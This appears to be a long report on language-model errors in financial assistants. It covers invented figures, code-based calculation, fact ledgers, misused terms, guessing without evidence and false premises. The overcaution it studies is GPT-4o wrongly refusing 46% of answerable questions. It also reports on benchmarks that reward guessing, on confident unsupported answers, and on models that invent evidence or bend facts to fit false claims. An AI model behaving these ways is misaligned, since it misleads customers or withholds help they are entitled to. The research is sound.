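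| Version | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Writing, concepts and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The original model's true rates were close to zero. Most of its flagged summaries had correctly copied a dollar amount or a phrase such as "remained stable".

The fine-tuned versions had learned stock phrases and inserted them regardless of the passage's subject. The version trained on financial writing used "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries, and the other used "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. One passage reported that data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, while both fine-tuned versions reported company revenue of $1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one case and 11% in the other.

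Training on calculations improved the model's arithmetic. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 calculations right to within 1%, while the original got none. But adding calculations to the training mix also made invented numbers more common. Li and Liu attribute this to every calculation example having a number in its answer, so the model never learns when to leave one out.

To check whether the larger amount of training was to blame, they also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was 64.6%, lower than with 1,000 examples. This suggests that the cause was the kind of training rather than the amount, although this version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

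Training a model on financial writing can make its errors harder to see, because it improves the style of answers whether or not it improves their accuracy. On an automatic quality scale from 1 to 5, one model's score after such training rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Its invented figures were phrased like those in a genuine report. Software can still find most of the overt ones. Li and Liu's detector missed only about 1% of those that two human annotators agreed on, but it missed nearly half of the inventions in each covert class. A customer is less able than the software to spot invented figures, because she cannot tell from a currency sign that the amount beside it is false.

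The study covers one small model, trained briefly on mostly artificial examples, and it tested summaries, not answers to questions. It doesn't show that larger financial models behave this way, but it gives a bank good reason to test any fine-tuned model on passages without figures, since a test made up only of calculations would have favoured the worst version in the study.

### Calculation by code

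The main remedy for arithmetic errors is to have the language model write a short program and let a computer run it. Researchers introduced the method in 2022 and 2023 under the names Program of Thoughts and Program-Aided Language Models. For the revenue question, the model would write something like this:

```python
revenue_2024 = 1240
revenue_2025 = 1178
change = (revenue_2025 - revenue_2024) / revenue_2024 * 100
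```

The computer returns −5.0 every time.

Even when the inputs are supplied, accuracy depends on the model. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on short financial calculations with the inputs provided. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right and once reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise. The newer Ministral 3 8B got 72 right, and whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped a minus sign. GPT-5 solved 49 of the 50 it was given. Python scored 100%, but this was guaranteed because it also produced the answer key.

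The best models rarely get simple sums wrong. Using code to do the calculations matters more for long calculations and for the small, cheap models that a firm might choose for a busy chat service. In *QuantEval* (2026), a test of quantitative finance, even GPT-5 scored below 60% on the reasoning questions. Models often identified the right formula but then got the arithmetic or the units wrong.

*CIFQA* (2026) reports mistakes with leap years, quarter boundaries and interest schedules, as well as rounding errors that built up over several steps. On calculation-heavy questions, its system of fixed tools scored 95.5%, while the general models it was compared with scored between 45% and 84%. The paper attributes these failures to "arithmetic hallucination", but they also include choosing the wrong interest rate, which a calculator can't correct.

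Code also greatly reduced arithmetic errors on FinQA. Shu and colleagues found 208 such errors with a basic retrieval system and 25 with their full system, which writes programs. Errors in extracting data fell by only about a third, and that improvement came from better search.

If a firm knows in advance which calculations customers will ask for, the model doesn't need to write the program either. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype, people wrote the functions beforehand, and the language model only put the results into sentences. A bank could do the same with early repayment charges. For the customer in the third year of her mortgage, a fixed function would take her balance, her start date and the tariff, and return £5,400. The model could not misapply the formula, but it could still pass the function the wrong start date.

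### What code does not fix

Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype also shows that a correct calculation can produce a false answer. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it left out margins and replied that revenue had risen by 7.6% to $7.10 billion. The percentage was right for the data it used, but the data came from a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker. An automatic check approved the answer because every number matched a calculated result. The developers knew that the prototype still relied on the sample file, so this is weak evidence of how often finished products fail in this way.

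More systematic evidence also suggests that most of the remaining errors come before the arithmetic. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinDeepIndicator*, had AI agents find data on the web and calculate financial indicators such as a company's ratio of liabilities to assets. The agents could run Python. Even the best got only about 40% of final answers right. The researchers examined 300 failures and recorded the first error in each:

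| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong data retrieved | 50.1% |
| Essential data missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong or partly wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Numerical calculation | 2.7% |
| Answered with the wrong quantity | 1.0% |

The 2.7% figure is a minimum, because counting only the first error leaves out any later arithmetic mistakes. But when Yang and colleagues supplied the formula and the data, accuracy generally rose above 80% for company accounts and economic statistics, which confirms that finding the inputs was the main difficulty. Accuracy stayed much lower for the harder indicators based on share prices, which often need calculations over a moving window of dates.

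Arithmetic was also a minor cause of errors in other tests, though its share varied. It accounted for 5 of the 100 errors examined in *FinMMDocR* (2025), where misreading the document was the most frequent problem. In *SAHM* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, calculation mistakes made up 20% of GPT-5's errors on accounting questions, while 70% came from misunderstanding or confusing accounting concepts.

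Some errors that researchers label as calculation errors may not involve arithmetic. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) re-examined the results of a competition on financial reasoning. In many cases, the reported value already determined the "calculated" one, so there was no separate calculation to get wrong. At least 11 of the 12 calculation errors by one joint winner, and 12 of the 13 by the other, were in such cases.

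*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) provides the evidence closest to a bank customer's situation, because it tested models on questions about credit card agreements. Of the 50 errors it analysed, 35 came from applying the wrong formula or contract rule, often after the model had found the right clause. For example, some models charged interest on fixed fees. Another seven errors were numerical, mostly miscounted days or arithmetic mistakes. Using a program for the calculations would correct the day counts, but it would still add interest to a fixed fee if the model supplied a formula that included it.

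Better models may not solve this. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and traced the causes of wrong results. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading the task or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight agents from other developers, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, such as recording a tax payment as money coming in, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

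### VeNRA's ledger of typed facts

If most errors come from reading, one response is to read each document once, with care, and store the results in a form that a program can use. Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, describes such a system, called VeNRA. It turns filings into a ledger in which every fact has its own row with fixed fields. The revenue figure from the worked example would look roughly like this:

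| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Example plc |
| Metric | Revenue |
| Value | 1,178 |
| Scale | 1,000,000 |
| Unit | EUR |
| Period | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Supporting quotation | "Revenue 1,178" |
| Match with source | Exact |

A language model then writes a program that uses these rows. The scale, currency and period are attached to each number, so the model no longer has to infer them from a table heading every time someone asks a question.

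Ordinary software, not a language model, fills in the rows that come from tables. It uses indentation to distinguish similar lines, so that inventory becomes "Assets > Current Assets > Inventory". It also makes exceptions to a table's scale. For example, it doesn't multiply earnings per share by a million when the rest of the table is in millions.

Agand uses a language model to extract facts from the text and adds two checks. The model has to supply a quotation from the source, and software searches for that quotation, or at least for the number in it. The software also compares the metric's name with the words in the passage and rejects the fact if fewer than 30% of the main words match. This second check is meant to stop the model from attaching a real number to an invented metric. The checks rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts, and the finished ledger had 3,065 rows, including those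 from tables.

VeNRA also labels each fact from the text as an actual value, a limit or a formula. Suppose a loan charges "SOFR plus 2.25%", where SOFR is a US benchmark interest rate. VeNRA labels this a formula and leaves the number blank, so a program can't use 2.25% as the loan's rate. The same precaution would suit a UK mortgage whose rate follows the Bank of England's.

Agand tested the ledger and the code separately and together, on questions from FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench. The paper's counts imply about 171 questions.

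| Search | Calculation | Exactly right | Unsupported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector search | Language model | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Ledger and improved search | Language model | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary vector search | Code | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| Ledger and improved search | Code | 49.1% | 1.2% |

Code alone added about one percentage point to accuracy. The ledger and improved search alone slightly lowered it, because the model often failed to produce a proper answer from the longer and denser material. Together they added ten points. They helped most on FinanceBench, where accuracy rose from 24.4% to 40.0%, and made no difference on TAT-QA, where the ordinary search already worked fairly well.

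The 1.2%, which Agand describes as a near-zero hallucination rate, counts only wrong answers with a number that has no basis in the source. A real number from the wrong row or year wouldn't count, although it would mislead an investor just as badly. On 171 questions, the fall from 4.1% to 1.2% is a change from seven answers to two, and about half of the answers were still not exactly right.

Failed searches remained the largest problem Agand reports, with 40 cases in the full system, down from 69. In another 13 cases, the program chose the wrong item from several similar ones. The code ran on the first attempt only 69% of the time, and it failed mainly on questions that combined several tables or needed a unit conversion the question did not mention. There were 64 questions that none of the four designs could answer.

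A ledger can also make a misreading permanent. Suppose VeNRA reads the sentence "revenue fell from €1,240 million to €1,178 million" and records €1,240 million as revenue for 2025. The quotation is genuine and the word "revenue" is in the passage, so the fact would pass both checks as Agand first defines them. Elsewhere the paper describes the second check as also confirming the company and the period, which should catch the mistake. If it doesn't, every program that uses that row will produce a wrong result, even if its arithmetic is correct. Agand therefore has the model compare the ledger with the original text before writing the program, and adds a small detector to check the result.

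## Misusing financial terms

An assistant can quote the right figure and still mislead a customer by giving it the wrong name. Many financial terms sound like synonyms, but the law, an industry convention or the contract gives each one its own meaning. These invented examples show what can happen when an assistant confuses them.

| Terms | Difference | Effect of confusing them |
|---|---|---|
| AER and APR | The annual equivalent rate (AER) is the interest that savings earn in a year, including compounding. The annual percentage rate (APR) is the yearly cost of borrowing, including compulsory fees. | A customer borrows £1,000 and repays it a year later with £60 interest and a £30 fee, so the APR is 9%. An assistant that treats the 9% as interest alone, like an AER, adds the fee again and quotes £1,120 instead of £1,090. |
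| EBITDA and adjusted EBITDA | EBITDA is a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The adjusted figure also leaves out costs that managers consider unusual. | A company with debts of €480 million has EBITDA of €100 million, or €150 million without its restructuring costs. It owes 4.8 times its EBITDA but only 3.2 times the adjusted figure, so it looks safer. |
| Deferred and waived payment | A customer still owes a deferred payment, usually with interest. She never has to make a waived one. | A borrower who defers three payments of £1,000 still owes £3,000. If the assistant tells her that the bank has waived them, she may spend the money. |
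| Guidance and regulated advice | Guidance explains the options. Regulated advice recommends one to a particular customer, and the adviser must make sure that it suits her. | A customer who thinks she has had advice may assume that somebody checked a pension transfer against her circumstances, when nobody did. |

Changing a modifier can mislead customers as much as changing a term. If a policy covers stolen bicycles "up to £1,000" and the assistant drops "up to", the owner of a £400 bicycle may expect £1,000. If a savings account requires "at least 30 days' notice" and the assistant writes "up to 30 days", a customer may give ten days' notice and lose interest on their savings. The word "may" often means that the bank can choose whether to do something. If the assistant changes "the bank may waive the charge" to "the bank waives the charge", a customer may expect a waiver that the bank never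 promised.

### Where the wrong meaning comes from

Many financial terms are also ordinary words. In British insurance, the "excess" is the part of a claim that the customer pays, but in everyday English it means a surplus. The everyday sense is far more common in a model's training text, so the model can wrongly use it when the context is weak. *TermGPT* (2025), a paper on training models to handle terminology, gives the example of a bank's model that reviews a loan application, takes "supervisor" to mean an executive, and so overlooks a missing disclosure to the company's supervisory board. Models also see few examples of such words, which make up only 0.08% of one Chinese legal dataset that the paper examined.

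Some terms change their meaning at a border. A credit card that charges 1.5% a month and no fees has an APR of 18% in the United States, where lenders multiply the monthly rate by twelve. In the UK the calculation includes compounding, so the same card has an APR of 19.6%:

$$1.015^{12}-1\approx 0.196$$

Other terms have no foreign equivalent. Under a Korean *jeonse* lease, the tenant pays the landlord a large deposit, often more than half the home's value, instead of monthly rent. The landlord returns it without interest when the lease ends. Many tenants borrow most of the deposit from a bank. A tenant who borrows 240 million won at 4% towards a deposit of 300 million pays the bank 800,000 won a month in interest and relies on the landlord to return the whole 300 million. A model will badly understate her risk if it treats the jeonse deposit as an ordinary security deposit, and will imply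 that she is buying the home if it treats the loan as a mortgage. Cho and colleagues note that benchmarks built around Western finance leave out jeonse.

Even within one country, a single term can refer to several correct figures. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Indian mutual fund that, over the same three years, returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor and paid its commission. An investor who asks for "the fund's return" could mean either rate, and the difference on a million rupees comes to about 29,300 rupees. Company accounts have the same problem. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, gives the example of Meta's operating income for 2023, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its apps segment.

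Acronyms are a worse problem because people use them freely. *FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,703 questions that investment professionals had typed into a search service. A language model counted at least three abbreviations or pieces of jargon in about 90% of them. One query concerned "MS trading revenue". MS stood for Morgan Stanley there, but it might stand for Microsoft in another query.

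A model may also take a definition or rule from its training instead of from a current document. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about the tax on selling fund units. It consistently applied India's old rule for long-term gains, which the government had replaced in July 2024. In their example, this gave a tax of 23,516 rupees instead of 26,145. The model got all five runs right when its instructions included the current rule. But when it was given a tool that still used the old rule, it repeated the tool's wrong result every time.

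Sometimes the assistant takes the wrong term from the customer's question. In another test, the assistant was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, meaning the money investors put in minus the money they took out. Its lookup tool returned one figure, vaguely labelled "growth". This was the change in the funds' assets over the month, which also includes market gains and losses. GPT-4.1 reported this figure, 84,955 crore rupees, as the net inflow, although it was 2.9 times the true net inflow.

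Misusing a financial term can reverse a conclusion. One question was whether funds that invest in large Indian companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of such companies. The funds had returned 8.2% and the data gave 7.6% for the index, so all nine answers were yes. But the 7.6% left out dividends. India's regulator requires funds to compare themselves with the version of the index that includes dividends, which had returned 8.9%, more than the funds.

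Three models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases when the tool returned a single ambiguous figure that was not the one requested, but gave only 7 wrong answers when it returned every candidate figure with a clear label. Most of the five other models that Yadav and colleagues tested did just as badly with the ambiguous figure. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest, was wrong in only 38 of 126 cases because it usually pointed out that the requested figure was missing or asked what the user meant. The researchers designed the questions to provoke this error, so the rates don't show how often customers will encounter it.

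### Tests of terminology

Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, ran one of the first tests of language models on financial terms. They asked models to expand 192 acronyms from a Wikipedia list and explain 160 obscure terms. GPT-4 expanded 82.5% of the acronyms correctly, and about 81% of the individual facts in its explanations agreed with Wikipedia. FinMA-7B, a small model with extra financial training, expanded only 30% of the acronyms correctly, compared with 40% for the general model it was built from.

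Some of GPT-4's errors were debatable. It expanded TIF as "time in force", which is how long an order to buy or sell shares stays open. Kang and Liu expected "tax increment financing", a way of paying for urban development. Both are real financial terms, and nobody could tell from the acronym alone which one was meant.

Later tests on acronyms found lower scores, but they used different lists, so the scores don't show that models have got worse. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) tested five general models on their own list without giving them any documents. The models correctly expanded 38% to 47% of the English acronyms and only 17% to 29% of the French ones. Further training on financial text raised these ranges to 48–52% and 28–37%. The company that built the trained models also wrote the test. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters (the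 adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the leading commercial models might do much better.

An assistant needs to use terms correctly in context as well as define them. *FinReasoning*, a harder test from China, comes closer to measuring this. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted one to three errors in long financial texts, asked 19 models to find, explain and correct them, and combined the results into a score out of 100. The models averaged 40.9 on misused terms and 52.7 on wrong facts. They had particular trouble finding the sentence with the error, scoring 20.6 for misused terms and 40.0 for wrong facts. They also scored about 41 overall on breaks in a text's logic, so misused terms were not uniquely difficult.

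GPT-5 scored highest on terms, at 64.3, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 63.1. The three models with specialised financial training scored between 12 and 21, below even the smallest general Qwen3 model, which scored 32.4. The specialised models were built on an older generation of Qwen, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model sold as a financial specialist may not be better at spotting misused terms.

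Cho and colleagues tested whether larger models are better at noticing planted errors. They used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters as detectors and compared the four kinds of contradictory error in their taxonomy. The larger detectors missed fewer number and modifier errors, but even the largest missed term errors almost as often as the smallest did. The researchers conclude that catching these errors takes financial expertise, because comparing the answer's wording with the source's is not enough.

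Some of the planned swaps between terms would matter to a borrower. One would replace repayment in equal instalments with repayment in equal amounts of principal, which is the sum borrowed. On a loan of £10,000 over five years at 6%, equal instalments cost £193 a month throughout. With equal principal, the payments start at £217 and fall every month. A borrower who budgeted for equal instalments but had an equal-principal loan would be £23 short in the first month.

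I'd treat the finding as a reason for caution rather than a general law. It comes from testing one family of models on errors that GPT-4o planted in Korean conversations. That part of the test probably had only about 80 contradictory errors, split among the four kinds, so a few cases could change the result. Across all four kinds, the detectors caught 53%, 70% and 65% of the errors, from the smallest model to the largest, so even the overall improvement with size was uneven.

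Some of the planted term errors may also have been too slight to count as errors. The Korean instructions for GPT-4o suggested replacing *ijayul* with *geumni*, but both words normally mean "interest rate". Human reviewers checked the planted errors and probably removed most swaps like this. A detector would have been right to accept any that remained.

The results of the Chinese test are also more encouraging about larger models. From the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 235-billion-parameter one, the score rose from 32.4 to 40.3 on terms and from 46.1 to 57.7 on facts, a gain of about a quarter in each case. The larger model still scored much lower on terms than on facts.

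Term errors also occur in live use. Experts attributed 11 of the 224 confirmed hallucinations in the Korean service to them. But there is little evidence on the latest models. Of these studies, only the one on Indian funds includes models from late 2026, and it tests how they label figures rather than whether they can define terms. None of the studies tests terms that a British bank customer would meet, such as AER, excess or payment deferral.

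### Glossaries, retrieved definitions and fixed wording

A bank can write a controlled glossary that gives one approved meaning for each term and lists the words that must not replace it. The entry for "payment deferral" might state that the customer still owes the money, that interest continues to accrue, and that the assistant must never call a deferral a waiver. If the term means different things for mortgages and credit cards, each product needs its own entry.

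The glossary can also help before the search, by spelling out the jargon in a question. Choi and colleagues had financial experts do this by hand for 500 queries. The precision of the best search method (the share of its results that were relevant) rose from 25.7% to 33.9%, while that of a plain keyword search rose only from 10.8% to 13.1%. An automatic glossary would probably help less than the experts did, because it can't reliably identify which meaning of "MS" the user intended.

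The system can also fetch the relevant definitions and give them to the writing model along with the passage. *XFinBench* (2025), a test of financial problem-solving, built its collection of definitions by taking terms from the indexes of finance textbooks and copying the definitions from the pages listed there. Three annotators then linked each question to the terms it needed, about 1.3 on average, and kept a link only if at least two of them agreed. An assistant for customers should give the definitions in a customer's own contract priority over a textbook's, because contracts can differ from textbooks. Loan agreements, for example, often define EBITDA in their own way.

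In an early test of this method, Kang and Liu let a small Llama 2 model search Wikipedia, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 93% on acronyms and from 67% to 91% on explanations. But they had also taken the acronyms from Wikipedia and marked the explanations against it, so the model could look up the correct answers. The test shows that a model can copy the right definition when it has it, but not that the system will find the right definition in a bank's documents.

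Clear labels may not stop a model from confusing two terms that are close in meaning. Yadav and colleagues renamed the fields in the ambiguous records from their test, so that "growth", for example, became a change in assets, and tried the new records on three small models. When the record was about a different company, fund or method from the one in the question, mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it held a figure closely related to the one requested, they fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. The models still reported the change in assets as the net inflow, because that was the term in the question.

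This is discouraging for glossaries, which need to distinguish closely related terms such as AER and APR. Results were much better when every candidate figure was labelled, which suggests that a system should supply related terms together so that the model can compare them. The two sets of results aren't quite comparable, however, because the labelled data included the correct figure and the ambiguous data did not.

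Definitions have clearer measured benefits for the model that checks an answer. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge answers from earlier models. Given the question and the data, it identified 23 of 44 mislabelled figures. It identified 40 when they added a data dictionary, a short neutral description of what each field measures. It wrongly rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers with the dictionary, compared with 15 without it. Even with the dictionary, the judge still approved 42 of 52 answers that picked one meaning of a vague question, such as the return for investors who buy directly, without telling the user.

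In one attempt to prevent the error, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. But the model asked the user a question in 33 cases instead of 1, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. When the data was clearly labelled, it still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases. Customers would soon tire of these questions, so a bank would need to let the model answer directly when the terms match.

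Training a model on financial text is another option. In tests by Caillaut and colleagues, it improved the expansion of acronyms at every model size, but the share of claims supported by the supplied documents fell from 90% to 84% for the largest model. The fall may not be real, because the automatic judge made obvious mistakes, such as giving a perfect score to an answer with the wrong year's cash flow.

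Where a term has legal effect, the safest approach is to use fixed wording approved by the bank's lawyers, such as "You still owe the payments you have deferred, and we will continue to charge interest on them." The model only selects the text, and ordinary software inserts it together with the amount from the customer's account. The model cannot paraphrase the text, so qualifiers such as "at least" and "may" stay intact along with the main term.

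Published measurements of how much approved text reduces errors are hard to find. A model can still select the deferral text for a customer whose payments the bank has waived, so the choice of text should depend wherever possible on the status recorded in the customer's account rather than on the model's interpretation of the question. The model can also add a friendly sentence that contradicts the approved text.

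## Answering without evidence and accepting false premises

An assistant should decline to give a figure when it has no evidence for one, but language models often give one anyway. This is called a false acceptance. A model can make a similar mistake when a question contains a false statement, by answering as though the statement were true.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and testing language models reward guessing. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate its training text. Many facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and a wrong date reads as fluently as the right one.

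Kalai and colleagues put a lower limit on the resulting errors by comparing writing with sorting. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Roughly,

$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{error rate in sorting}$$

so a model that can't separate valid statements from invalid ones will also write invalid ones. The limit is approximate, and it is most informative when there are far more possible wrong statements than right ones. For facts without a pattern, it implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A bank's charges resemble birthdays in this respect, because nothing in the name of a five-year mortgage implies a charge of 3%.

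A model could still avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". Developers adjust their models after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. But the tests they use to measure progress mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading rules might still score an answer with some hallucinations above "I don't know".

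OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how such scoring can mislead. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

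Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search fails. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) provides some experimental support for the argument. It tested several ways of training models to answer from supplied passages. Training on answers alone gave the best scores on ordinary questions because the model never learned to abstain. Training on whether the evidence was sufficient reduced unsupported answers to 9.5%. The hardest cases were passages that mentioned the right names but lacked the fact that linked them. A similar case would be a search for the mortgage customer that finds only the two-year tariff, which comes from the right bank and covers the right kind of charge but is for the wrong product.

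Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show how much of any model's guessing this causes. In a retrieval system, passages that look like evidence are probably a separate cause of guessing.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

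$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. Ordinary tests have a threshold of 0. At $t=0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.)

The same reasoning works in pounds. Suppose that, compared with getting no answer, a right answer is worth $G$ to the customer and a wrong one costs her $L$. Answering then pays on average when

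$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a customer asks where to find her statements in the bank's app, a right answer might save her £1 worth of time and a wrong one might waste the same amount. The assistant may as well offer its best guess if that guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

A right answer to the question about leaving the mortgage might save her a phone call worth £10. If the assistant tells her there is no charge and she closes the mortgage, she loses £5,400, so the threshold is 5,400 ÷ 5,410, or 99.8%. But if the bank always shows customers the exact charge before they commit, the wrong answer might cost her only £90 in fees for a new mortgage that she then abandons. That lowers the threshold to 90%.

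Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. This objection is fair for a general test, but a bank has an easier task because it can set separate thresholds for a limited number of subjects and estimate what its own customers would lose.

The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Very high thresholds are also hard to verify, because at 99.8% a bank would expect only two errors in every thousand answers. For early repayment charges, using a fixed function to read the tariff is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

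Newer models do better on tests that penalise guessing. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

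Better recall doesn't always mean less guessing, however. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got another 22% wrong. It gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Too cautious or too willing

Cho and colleagues tested how often two models make such errors when nobody plants them. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each wrote a reply for the 404 samples in K-FinHallu that had no planted error. GPT-5-mini compared each reply with the original answer and its supporting text, and a keyword search identified refusals. Together these checks labelled 282 of the 808 replies as hallucinations:

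| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal | 186 | 3 |
| False acceptance | 14 | 44 |
| Contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant | 14 | 21 |
| Total, out of 404 | 214 | 68 |

GPT-4o wrongly refused in 46% of all cases. Gemini almost never did, but it was three times as likely as GPT-4o to answer without evidence. Content errors were much rarer, at 3.5% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for Gemini.

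The false acceptances are puzzling because a false acceptance requires missing evidence, and these were supposed to be the faithful samples. Cho and colleagues don't explain them, but the most likely reason is that some of the 404 samples were correct refusals, in which none of the passages contained the answer. Other scores in the paper imply that there were 52 of these. If all the false acceptances came from this group, Gemini answered 44 of the 52 questions it should have declined, and GPT-4o answered 14.

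Those rates are uncertain. The paper also states that 9.7% of the whole benchmark lacked evidence. At that rate, there would be only 39 such questions here, fewer than Gemini's 44 false acceptances. Some of the labels may be the judge's mistakes. The keyword search could have counted a useful reply as a refusal, such as "I can't confirm your exact charge, but the tariff gives 3%". Both models are now old, so the test is better evidence that models differ in caution than of how current models behave.

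In the live Korean service, false acceptance was more common than false refusal. Experts counted 65 false acceptances and 11 false refusals among the 224 confirmed hallucinations, though assessors may notice a wrong answer more easily than a needless refusal.

Sometimes the question, rather than the documents, lacks the information needed for an answer. A customer might ask what a £10,000 loan would cost each month without saying how long she wants to borrow the money. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) created similar problems for *RealFin* by removing essential details, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from exam-style questions in English and Chinese.

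Dai and colleagues took a question stating that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points, removed the number, and asked how large the fall would be. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 from the options and gave a confidence of 85. When they replaced that option with "none of the above", the model wrote, "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer."

On questions where "none of the above" was correct, GPT-5.1-mini chose it 68% of the time in English and 31% in Chinese. The open model GPT-OSS-120B chose it 89% of the time in English, but its explanations identified the missing detail in only 21% of cases. Its average confidence was 96%. Fin-R1-7B, a small financial model, identified the missing detail in 42% of cases, the highest rate among the eight models whose explanations Dai and colleagues checked.

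Customers don't choose from a list of options, so these percentages won't apply to a bank's assistant. But they show why counting correct refusals isn't enough. A model that declines without identifying what information is missing can't ask the customer for it.

### Questions with a false premise

An individual savings account (ISA) lets people in the UK save or invest up to a yearly limit without paying tax on the returns. In September 2025, as part of a wider test, the consumer organisation Which? asked several AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The question deliberately overstated the limit, which was £20,000 at the time.

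In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000. A saver who followed that advice might have paid in more than the tax authority allows. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected the limit, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Refusing to answer would have been safe, but those two replies were the most useful because someone who asks this question probably has £25,000 to invest and still needs help with it.

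This was a single question put to models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't provide an error rate. In response to Which?, OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's built-in search tool for researching consumer products. Search might have helped here, but only if the model had compared the limit it found with the figure in the question.

An answer that accepts a false premise can be hard to detect because each statement in it may be reasonable. For example, "You could split the money between cash and shares" is not false in itself. The customer's mistaken figure of £25,000 for the allowance is also part of the conversation, so a detector could treat it as supported unless it checks the figure against the firm's documents.

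*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested the problem on a larger scale, though not in finance. The study turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of assumption, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

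Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made the models more decisive. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 replies in which two models had supported false claims. In 43% of the replies, the models selected or misrepresented facts to fit the claim, and in about 12% they invented evidence.

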